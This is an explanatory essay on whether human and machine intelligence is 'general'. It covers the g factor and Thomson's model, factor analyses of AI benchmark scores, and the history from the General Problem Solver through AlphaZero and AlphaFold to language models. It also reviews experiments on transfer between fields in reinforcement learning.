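This answer is only partly right. A rule that takes the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions and returns a yes or a no can be written as a table with 2³⁰ rows, or about a billion. If the table has no pattern, it can only be learned row by row, which takes 34 years at one row a second. So there are indeed simple-sounding things that nobody could master. But with 300 questions, the table has more rows than the observable universe has atoms, and no computer could store it either. If we count all possible problems, every physical machine can handle only a tiny fraction of them and nothing is "general", so Hassabis is right to want a less demanding meaning of the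 word.

The argument from Turing machines has the opposite fault. A 1980s home computer could also compute anything computable with unlimited time and memory, and nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. What a brain or a machine could do with unlimited resources doesn't tell us what it can learn in practice.

Both sides can accept that people learn a far wider range of things than chimpanzees do, and that the human range has limits, some of them surprising. How wide the range is and what sets its limits both matter for predictions about machines, but whether to call it "general" is mostly a question about words.

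### What the g factor measures

People also cite differences between individuals as evidence for general intelligence. In the discussion with Armstrong, one participant pointed to John von Neumann, who did important work in mathematics, physics and computing. Another replied that there seem to be quite a lot of "crazy" chess grandmasters, mathematicians and composers. Such anecdotes are weak evidence because anyone can choose the ones that suit their case. Psychologists study the question more systematically by giving many people many different tests and seeing how the scores correlate.

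In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on different mental tests almost all correlate positively. People who do well on a vocabulary test tend to do better than average at mental arithmetic and at puzzles with shapes. Psychologists have found this pattern, called the positive manifold, in many populations and with many sets of tests.

Spearman proposed that a single unobserved quantity, g, explained why scores on different tests are positively correlated. In the simplest version of the theory, each test score is the sum of two parts. One part is g multiplied by a number called the test's loading, and the other is specific to that test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. If vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 and arithmetic a loading of 0.7, their scores should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Factor analysis starts with a table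 of correlations and finds the loadings that fit it best.

Principal component analysis is a closely related method. It finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people, and reports the share that it captures. If there are k tests and each pair of them correlates at r, the share is

(1 + (k − 1) · r) / k

Ten tests that all correlate at 0.5 therefore give a share of (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55%. For real tests of people, the share is typically 40% to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

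The g factor is useful for prediction, since people with higher scores tend to go further in education, do better at their jobs and have better health. It is also stable, and Krakauer cites a finding that g scores correlated at more than 0.95 between sets of tests that different psychologists had put together to measure different abilities. But Krakauer distinguishes this statistical regularity from the theory that a single capacity in the brain, such as processing speed or "mental energy", causes it, and one can accept the regularity without accepting the theory.

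### Thomson's model: a general factor without a general ability

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that independent abilities can produce the same pattern. A simple version of his model gives a mind 100 modules. Their strengths vary from person to person, and they vary independently, so someone with a strong first module is no more likely than anyone else to have a strong second one. Each test draws on 50 of the modules, picked at random, and the score is the sum of their strengths. If every module's strength has a variance of 1, the correlation between two tests follows in four steps:

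1. Each test score is the sum of 50 independent strengths, so its variance is 50.
2. A module in the first test has a one-in-two chance of being in the second test too, so the tests share about 25 modules.
3. Only the shared modules make the two scores rise and fall together, so their covariance is about 25.
4. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, or 25/50 = 0.5.

In ten tests of this kind, the first principal component accounts for about 55% of the variance, well within the range for real tests. Yet the model contains no general ability. Each module has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being used in all ten tests, so usually no module is common to all of them.

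The model can also reproduce the agreement between different sets of tests. Suppose two psychologists each make up 20 tests, again choosing 50 modules at random for each test. People's total scores on the two sets will correlate at about 0.95, because both totals roughly measure the average strength of a person's modules. The high agreement between real sets of tests is therefore not evidence for a single ability either.

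Someone in the discussion with Armstrong made a similar comparison to sport. A person with a bad leg will do worse than average at tennis, sprinting, boxing and even table tennis, so scores at different sports should correlate, and one could calculate a "sports quotient" from them. The scores would correlate because most sports use several of the same separate body parts, such as legs, lungs and eyes, not because the body has a single organ of sport.

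Thomson's model shows that g doesn't imply a single general ability, but it doesn't rule one out, since a mind with one would produce the same correlations. Krakauer mentions other possible explanations, including one in which abilities start out separate and help each other develop.

The correlation between tests also depends on how widely they share modules. If each test used 10% of the modules instead of half, the correlation would be about 0.1, and if each had its own private set, it would be zero. The mind in the example is therefore very different from a collection of Deep Blues, because any two of its tasks share about half their modules. Improving a few modules would help with many tasks, so Thomson's model gives little support to an argument against broad ability in machines.

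The g factor also has little to do with the difference between people and chimpanzees, because factor analysis works on differences between the individuals who take the tests. Suppose every person had the same powerful, all-purpose ability to learn. It would explain why people can do chemistry and chimpanzees can't, but it would not contribute to the correlations between people's scores, because it would not vary. A species could have general intelligence in this sense without a g factor, and finding a g factor in a species doesn't show that it has much general intelligence.

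### Factor analyses of AI models

Someone replying to Wei Dai and others in the 2014 discussion wrote that the correlations between human abilities "need not exist for AIs". Researchers can now check for such correlations by treating AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

Early results conflicted. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Soon afterwards, Ilić and Gignac found one general factor. The *ADELE technical blog*, on AI evaluation, attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests diverse enough to cover human abilities, and AI researchers have not yet done the same for machines.

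Later analyses mostly find one large factor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, published its analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, in late 2025. Four more followed in 2026. Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used results from a public leaderboard of open models. Krakauer analysed standard benchmarks, as did Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. *AGC-Bench* covered tests of creativity.

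| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance in the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks from 2023 onwards | about half |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 language and reasoning tasks | 72% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creative work | 81.5% |

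These percentages are not fully comparable. Kearns's figure is a share of the variance that all the factors explain together, not of the total variance. The percentages also depend on the number of tests. By the formula above, the largest component would account for 20% of the variance in five uncorrelated tests, but only 2% in 50. Still, most of these figures are higher than the 40% to 60% that is typical for people.

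The correlations also extend across subjects. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank the models tested on them. The median correlation is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for two in different categories.

### Time and size as explanations

A set of AI models differs from a random sample of people because developers build each model to improve on its predecessors and train many of them on much the same internet text. A sample that runs from 2020 to 2025 resembles a class in which some pupils are five years old and others are fifteen. The older pupils will do better at reading, arithmetic and long jump, so the three scores will correlate strongly even if only age links them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* also warns that models released years apart will differ on almost any task.

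To try to remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, and found that models that beat the line on one benchmark also beat it on the others. The largest component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so the general trend explains only part of the pattern.

The same paper's title refers to a "fall" of the general factor, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The largest component accounted for 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. When Krakauer added the models one by one to a growing sample, the share stayed above 90%.

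Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores and found an average correlation of −0.24 between the remainders. Krakauer takes this as a sign of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor, but the subtraction itself made a figure close to this inevitable. When five benchmarks count about equally towards the general factor, the remainders for each model add up to roughly zero, so their average correlation has to be about −1/4. After the subtraction, competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic with writing short programs. These pairs are more informative than the average and suggest some real grouping of skills, although 19 models are a small basis for it.

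Model size could also explain the correlation between tasks, since a model with more parameters tends to do better at everything. Kearns estimated how well a model of each size should do on each task, then correlated the differences between the actual and estimated scores. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounts for some of the correlation, but most of it remains.

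Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. The main evidence is an analysis that includes size and rescales the scores to account for lucky guesses and for scores levelling off near 100%. In this analysis, the dominant factor splits into three, which explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the variance. However, when Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out, the three main factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%. The rescaling therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, and including size made little difference. Whether AI models have one big factor or several may depend on how their scores are scaled.

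Even if the factor did stand for size, that would leave open why size helps with so many tasks. Perhaps a bigger model has a better general method for solving problems. Or perhaps it just has room for more separate skills, like Thomson's minds if they differed in how many modules they had. Either would make large models better at many tasks.

*AGC-Bench* has a similar difficulty with creativity. After controlling for the models' reasoning scores, it finds that the largest factor still accounts for 76.8% of the variance in the creativity scores, and takes this to mean that creativity is not just reasoning. But any set of reasoning tests measures general capability imperfectly, so controlling for those scores does not remove all of its influence.

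### What a common factor leaves out

A strong general factor is compatible with large and strange gaps in what AI models can do. Correlations between test scores depend on how models differ from one another, not on their average score. If every model scored 40 points lower on tests with pictures, the correlations would stay the same, and so would the general factor.

Haznitrama and colleagues found both things together. Besides their factor analysis, they gave ten models from 2025 tests that psychologists use on people. One was a memory game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens. The eleven people who played it averaged at least 0.84 out of 1 on every version. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 on a version with only pictures, and 0.99 when the researchers added a written description that contained no new information. For eight of the ten models, the difficulty of the versions was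 weakly or even inversely related to their difficulty for people.

This makes it difficult to put people and models on one scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, attempts to compare them on four separate scales of skill instead, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty suits both. A general factor among models can help predict which model will do better on a new test, but it is not evidence that a model that beats people at one thing will beat them at another.

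A second limitation is the choice of tests. A factor can only summarise the tests that went into it, and AI benchmarks mostly cover a few kinds of work, such as mathematics, science questions and programming. Epoch AI suggests finding a test of something unusual and checking whether its scores still follow the general factor. The results from Haznitrama and colleagues provide a partial check, and they are mixed. The models' average across the psychological tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But one of the psychological tests, a picture version of Raven's matrices in which the test-taker completes a grid of shapes, correlated at only 0.09. This is surprising because psychologists regard Raven's matrices as one of the best single measures of g in people. With so few models, either figure could change a lot in a larger sample.

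Tests designed to measure intelligence may also be a poor guide to how useful a model is. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, November 2025) compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Models that did better on the puzzles did not reliably get better ratings. The puzzle scores also did not match up well with scores on practical tasks such as picking out names and dates from a text.

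The comparison relies on charts, which show that the rankings differ but give little idea of how good a predictor a puzzle score is. LMArena is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because people may prefer a confident or friendly answer to a correct one. The differing rankings are consistent with the high correlations in Epoch AI's data. Even a correlation of 0.73 leaves about half of the variation in one score unexplained by the other, so two tests can easily disagree about which of two good models is better.

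Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure generality directly and drop the assumption of an underlying intelligence. They define generality as average performance on all the tasks that matter. A model then gets credit only for what it can do, so evaluators don't infer many untested abilities from one impressive score. As with the definitions of intelligence discussed earlier, though, someone has to decide which tasks matter and how much. Dhar and colleagues also propose a second measure, based on how closely a model's successes cluster when tasks are ordered from easy to hard. A model that could do only the easiest tasks would count as highly general on this measure, so the measure would be of little use without a separate one for capability.

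### One ability, or many that developers improve together?

Epoch AI describes two ways a general factor could arise. In the "deep" case, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves results on everything. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

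After the general factor, the next component in the analysis picked out models that were good at acting on a computer over many steps but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the "Claudiness" in the title. Anthropic had put particular effort into programming and computer use, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent case. The component was only borderline statistically significant, and the models are now old, but the same reasoning applies to any developer with unusual priorities.

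Developers spend money on specialised training data, such as simulated office tasks for a single industry, and this might be stronger evidence for the contingent case. They would have less reason to pay for such data if one underlying ability were enough for every task. But this isn't conclusive either, because training on one industry's tasks may also make a model better at others.

The difference matters a great deal for forecasts. If one ability lies behind every skill, progress in programming should bring progress in law, medicine and persuasion without further effort. If developers are improving many abilities separately, models can still become better at almost everything, but only while someone funds the work on each ability. Researchers have to train a model on one kind of task and measure how much better it gets at another to find out which is closer to the truth.

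## How machine learning became capable without copying people

Several founders of AI research expected to build a general reasoner first and then apply it to chess, translation and medicine. They imagined a machine that, like a person, would understand a problem, reason its way to a solution, and reuse that understanding wherever it was relevant.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, uses an old puzzle to show the appeal of this ideal. A chessboard has two opposite corners removed, leaving 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover it? A program could try every arrangement. A person may notice that every domino covers one dark and one light square, while the two missing corners had the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. This argument also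 works for larger boards, whereas the program's search settles only this one.

The systems that made AI famous mostly did not succeed by reproducing this kind of insight.

### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon made the most direct attempt at the ideal in 1957, with a program called the General Problem Solver, or GPS. Newell and Simon (1958) described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. GPS was the first program to separate a strategy for solving problems from the knowledge of any particular problem. The strategy, means-ends analysis, has four steps:

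1. Compare the present state with the goal and pick out the most important difference.
2. Look up an operation that reduces differences of that kind.
3. If the operation is possible, carry it out and start again.
4. If it is not possible, make a new goal of bringing about the conditions for it, and apply the same steps to that goal.

The Tower of Hanoi suits this strategy well. The player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The most important difference between the current position and the goal is that the largest disc is on the wrong peg. The smaller discs are in its way, so moving them becomes the new goal, and so on down to the smallest disc. Newell and Simon thought that people solve problems in much this way, and compared the program's steps with what students said while thinking aloud.

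Simon had high hopes for such programs. In a speech that Roitblat quotes, he said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in "a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

GPS solved puzzles and proved theorems in logic, but it never solved a substantial problem from outside the laboratory. One reason is the combinatorial explosion. If 10 operations are possible at each step, there are a million sequences of 6 steps and 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps. At a million sequences a second, checking all the 20-step sequences would take about three million years. Means-ends analysis shortens the search only if reducing the most obvious difference leads towards the goal. In many real problems, the solver has to move further from the goal before it can reach it, or removing one difference brings back another.

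The other reason is that people had to supply the possible states, the operations and the list of differences that each operation reduces. They could do this for the Tower of Hanoi, but nobody knows how to write such a list for running a hospital. Roitblat argues that AI has succeeded only on problems that already had this kind of structure, or that people had first reformulated to fit it. GPS was general in that one strategy worked on many puzzles, but the strategy was too weak for anything harder.

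### Chess by search, then by self-play

Chess has all the structure GPS needed, since the rules define every position and every legal move. Even so, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that a program would need general intelligence to win at it. Deep Blue won with a search that no human player could carry out.

The basic method, called minimax, assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. The program scores each of its possible moves by the worst result the opponent could force, then picks the move with the highest score. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead for each side requires examining 35¹², or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸, positions. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so it would have needed more than 500 years.

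But the program doesn't need to examine most of those positions, because once it has found one reply that ruins a move, it can skip the other replies to that move. In the best case this leaves about 2 × 35⁶ positions, or 3.7 billion, which Deep Blue could examine in about 18 seconds. It scored the positions at the end of each line with a formula. Its engineers and their chess advisers had chosen the formula's thousands of features, such as the safety of the king.

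In 2017 DeepMind replaced the handmade formula with a neural network that learned from games against itself. AlphaZero started with only the rules and repeated the following cycle:

1. The network takes in a position and produces a probability p for each move, along with an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
2. A search uses these numbers to concentrate on promising lines. Its outcome is a new set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's own.
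3. The program plays a whole game in this way and records the actual result, z.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π·log p, which brings v closer to the real results and p closer to the search's choices.

A better network improves the search, and a better search gives the network better examples to learn from. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, one of the best conventional programs. It still won a match of 1,000 games by 155 wins to 6, with the rest drawn.

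The same training method produced top players of Go and of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network takes in an 8 × 8 board and chooses from 4,672 moves, while the Go network takes in a 19 × 19 board and chooses from 362, so the chess network could not take in a Go position. The general method produced networks that could each play only one game, which is partly why Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson could disagree about what its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, implied. The method also requires exact rules, a clear winner and tens of millions of practice games, which few jobs offer.

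### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 the second version of DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted shapes with a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in the field's regular blind test. The organisers regarded scores of about 90 as comparable to laboratory results.

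AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its chain and from similar chains in other species, without simulating the folding. If two positions far apart on the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. The network builds a table of how every pair of positions relates, then turns the table into coordinates in space. It learned to do this from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had worked out over several decades.

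Its designers built in a good deal of their own knowledge. For example, for any three points A, B and C, the distance from A to C can never be more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The designers arranged the network's calculations in such triangles to help it produce tables that describe a possible object. This helps with proteins but would not help with translating a letter.

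### How language models became broad

Up to this point, critics of general intelligence could say that every successful system was specialized. Language models are different, mainly because of their training data.

During the first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/64 gives a loss of 6 bits. The right answer is always the next word in the text, so nobody has to label the examples.

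This single task includes many others. Knowing history helps in predicting the end of a sentence about a treaty. If an English paragraph comes before its French version, predicting the French amounts to translating. Predicting the steps of a worked sum requires arithmetic, and predicting the last chapter of a detective story requires keeping track of who was where. The same parameters have to handle all of these tasks, and the developers never had to list the subjects because the people who wrote the text had already covered them.

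Language models, then, do copy people in the sense that they copy what people wrote, whereas GPS was supposed to copy how people think. Copying text has drawbacks. A model gets a low loss by predicting what a writer would probably put, so a popular mistake counts as a good prediction. Text also contains little about skills that people rarely write down, such as how firmly to hold an egg.

### How they became deeper in some fields

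In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries to solve problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. This requires some way to tell which attempts succeeded. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled problems from six fields and used three kinds of checker:

- For mathematics, logic puzzles and questions about tables, a program compares the final answer with the known one.
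- For code, a computer runs the model's program on a set of tests, and the program has to pass all of them.
- For science, where a right answer can take many forms, a second language model judges whether the answer matches the reference.

A common version of the training compares a group of attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts and 4 are right. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt is 0.75 above average, or 1.73 standard deviations, and training makes it more likely in proportion. Each wrong attempt is 0.58 standard deviations below average and becomes less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from them. This is why Cheng, Hao and colleagues threw out problems that a weak model almost always solved or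 a strong model never solved. Together with other filters, this cut their collection from 685,000 problems to 92,000.

Does this training teach new skills, or does it make a model use more reliably what it could already do? Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students, and BoxNet is a reasoning task that was not in the training:

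| Test | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 1,024 attempts, before | 1,024 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

On AIME, the trained model was right about twice as often on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the untrained model solved slightly more of the 30 problems: 27 (90.0%) against 25 (83.3%). On BoxNet, the trained model was better by both measures.

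Cheng, Huang and colleagues also sorted the solutions by method. After training, the model used an average of 2.66 methods per problem, down from 3.24. In 12.7% of its answers, it used a method that had not appeared in the untrained model's 16 attempts at that problem. Those methods may not have been new to the model, because if the untrained model used a method 2% of the time, 16 attempts would have a 72% chance of missing it.

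So "depth" here means, at least, much greater reliability on problems with checkable answers. It may also mean new skill on tasks where the original model hardly ever succeeds.

### Moravec's paradox and the tasks that fell

The order in which machines mastered tasks surprised almost everyone. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a shorter version, "easy things are hard", from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

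Moravec's explanation was that animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning is recent, and he called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". People see and walk without effort, so they don't notice how much work is involved and cannot write down rules for it the way they can for logic. Simon believed that nothing of interest in cognition takes less than a tenth of a second, which is about the time it takes to recognise one's mother. GPS accordingly began with symbols that people had prepared, and left out perception.

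Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, found that Moravec's asymmetry had proved "surprisingly resilient". But it is an uncertain guide to what machines will master next. In 2021, Mitchell listed conversation among the effortless human skills that were hardest for machines, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year. Conversation leaves enormous amounts of text to learn from, unlike walking down a crowded pavement. How much data exists, and how easily a computer can check the results, may matter as much as how long a skill took to evolve.

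Several of these tasks were thought to require full intelligence before machines could do them. A reader of *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* used the common name for such tasks, "AI-complete", which means that solving one would require solving all of AI. Translation was one of them. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that no machine could translate well without knowing about the world. In "The box was in the pen", the word "pen" has to mean a child's enclosure, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. To work this out, the machine would need a universal encyclopaedia, and Bar-Hillel thought supplying one was an absurd idea.

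Translation programs then improved for decades by counting which phrases matched in large collections of translated documents, and later by training neural networks on the same material. No one wrote the encyclopaedia, but language models translate such sentences well because they have picked up much of what an encyclopaedia contains by learning to predict text. Bar-Hillel was right that translation needed broad knowledge, but it did not require anyone to work out how people understand sentences.

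Roitblat warns against inferring a system's method from its success, and this applies to translation as much as to chess. Knowing how a language model was trained isn't enough to infer its method either. "It only predicts the next word" describes how developers trained the model, but not what the trained network does to predict well.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from this history. Researchers repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but progress levelled off. The breakthroughs came from methods that kept improving as computers became faster, such as search and learning. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because much of what the researchers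 knew about their subjects turned out not to be needed.

When Sutton wrote that "general methods" win, "general" described the methods, not the intelligence of the systems they produce. AlphaZero fits the lesson, but each of its networks could play only one game. The lesson gives no reason to expect that a system trained in one field will do well in another.

A general method is not enough on its own either. GPS had one, but faster computers helped it only a little because the number of possibilities grew much faster than their speed. AlphaFold doesn't fit Sutton's lesson neatly, since it combined large-scale learning with a design made for protein geometry. Language models don't fit neatly either, because they use enormous amounts of computing but also absorb a vast amount of human knowledge from text. Sutton has questioned whether they are an example of what he meant.

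This history supports the critics of general intelligence on one important point, which is that none of these advances came from a theory of general thought. Anyone who waited for such a theory before expecting progress would have missed them all. Mitchell describes a "first-step fallacy", in which people treat every impressive program as a step on a continuous path to general AI. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards reaching the moon.

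Mitchell lists both Deep Blue and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, among the systems that people had hailed as first steps. Deep Blue's chess chips led to nothing broader, whereas developers reached today's broad systems by enlarging and extending the method behind GPT-3. One trained model now writes code, explains contracts and translates letters, so critics who expected AI to remain a collection of separate narrow tools were wrong. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made a more careful version of their prediction when he forecast many specialised services.

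Roitblat's further objection is that people still do the hard part. They choose the data, the network design, the training task and the rewards, and the machine only adjusts parameters. This describes the division of labour fairly, but "only" is misleading, because the ability to translate is in those parameters and no person put it there by hand. Roitblat also held that such models could not solve insight problems that nobody had solved before, but models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had left open.

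### Does training in one field help in another?

A single model that covers many fields could still consist of separate skills. Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments on transfer, mostly by training a model on mathematics and testing it on something else.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models trained on mathematics. They found that most models' gains did not carry over to other fields, but that the training method made a large difference. In a controlled comparison, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in two ways. With reinforcement learning, its score on a programming test rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, and its instruction-following score stayed at about 70%. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a stronger model's worked solutions, the programming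 score fell to 21.9% and the instruction-following score to 42.3%.

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) agrees that reinforcement learning on mathematics does less damage to other skills, but finds only limited gains outside mathematics. Cheng, Huang and colleagues then gave the same mathematics problems to two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, and used reinforcement learning on both:

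| Test | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 14.0 → 25.2 | 17.4 → 21.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

Both improved at mathematics, but on each of the other four tests one improved and the other got worse. If mathematics strengthened a single ability used in all five tests, both should have improved on all of them.

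Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest a mechanism that can produce both effects. Suppose a model facing a new task uses algebra 50% of the time, exhaustive search 30% and recall of a known fact 20%. Mathematics training rewards algebra and search equally and never rewards recall. In the idealised version of their theory, recall disappears while algebra and search keep their relative proportions, so search rises to 30/80, or 37.5%. The model gets better at tasks that need search and can no longer do tasks that need recall. Transfer then depends on whether two tasks share strategies, much as Thomson's tests were correlated because they shared modules.

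Some apparent transfer may only be an improvement in how the model presents its answers. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, planning scores on ACPBench rose from 10.7% to 65.4% after training on mathematics. But Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured 54.3% on the same benchmark for the same model without that training. The difference presumably lies in how the two teams asked the questions or read the answers, and if so, most of the rise was not a gain in planning. Poor presentation can also hide ability. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training a base model on code could make the format of its answers to other questions so inconsistent that the scoring program failed to find them.

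The same doubt applies to part of the evidence on law, finance and medicine. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 percentage points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 on tests of law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. Yet one of the earlier versions scored 3.3% on medical questions whose answer is yes, no or maybe. Guessing would score far higher, so something other than a lack of medical knowledge must have lowered the score.

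Hu and colleagues also trained a small model on 40,000 problems from one field at a time, which is better evidence because only the field changed. Training on mathematics helped with code, but neither mathematics nor code helped with the knowledge-heavy fields. The benefit to code is uncertain, because *Can One Domain Help Others?* found that mathematics training often made models worse at code.

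Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained models on each of their six fields separately. The models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other fields, but they needed specific training to improve at logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found much the same in a smaller model, whose score on a mathematics test rose by about 20 points whichever field it trained on. Its scores on logic and puzzles barely changed without logic or puzzle training.

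It would be strange if training on puzzles improved a model's mathematics but training on mathematics did not improve its puzzle-solving. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest more simply that the models' original training text already contained a great deal of mathematics, and that almost any later training brings out the ability they gained from it. They cite an experiment in which even rewarding wrong answers improved a model's mathematics. If they are right, much of what looks like transfer between fields comes from the breadth of the original training.

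*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) gives similar evidence from models that learned mathematics or code without any earlier training on general text. These models could write coherent solutions in their own field, but none of the models tested carried its skill over to the other field.

A model can also learn a skill from a teacher without practising that skill. In on-policy distillation, a smaller model writes its own answers and a stronger model corrects them as it writes. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that smaller models given only code or science questions generally improved at mathematics as well. The choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the questions. So labelling a training set "code" or "science" does not always accurately describe what a model learns from it.

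Developers need not rely on transfer, because they can train one model on many fields at once. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model on all six fields together, it did about as well in each as a model trained on that field alone, and sometimes better. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 77% on a standard mathematics test, while a competing model of the same size trained only on mathematics scored 87%. On logic puzzles, their model scored 39% and the mathematics model scored less than 1%.

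These results fit what Epoch AI called the contingent case, in which abilities improve together because developers work on all of them, better than they fit the idea of a single ability behind every skill. They come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may transfer more between fields. Hu and colleagues found no sign of this in the range they tested, where larger models gained more in the field they trained on than outside it. Training on a mix of fields also works only where someone can mark the answers. A program can't check a legal strategy or a hiring decision the way it checks a sum, so progress in such work depends more on transfer or on less reliable judges.

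## How uneven the strongest AI systems are

The transfer experiments mostly used fairly small models that anyone can download. The leading systems of late 2026 were trained far more, and on far more kinds of work, but they are uneven too. They have helped to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but they sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a photograph. Researchers call this pattern jaggedness, meaning very high ability at some tasks and low ability at others that look similar or that people find easier.

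Someone who points to the mugs and calls a system "not general" could mean any of three things:

- It cannot do some kinds of task at all. This is a gap in coverage.
- It can do the task, but not every time. This is a gap in reliability.
- It needs much more practice than a person to pick up a skill that nobody trained it for. This is a gap in learning.

A single failure doesn't show which gap caused it. Repeating the task helps, because a model that is sometimes right for good reasons has the skill and lacks only reliability. If it is always wrong, the next step is to let it practise and see whether it improves.

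### Open problems in mathematics

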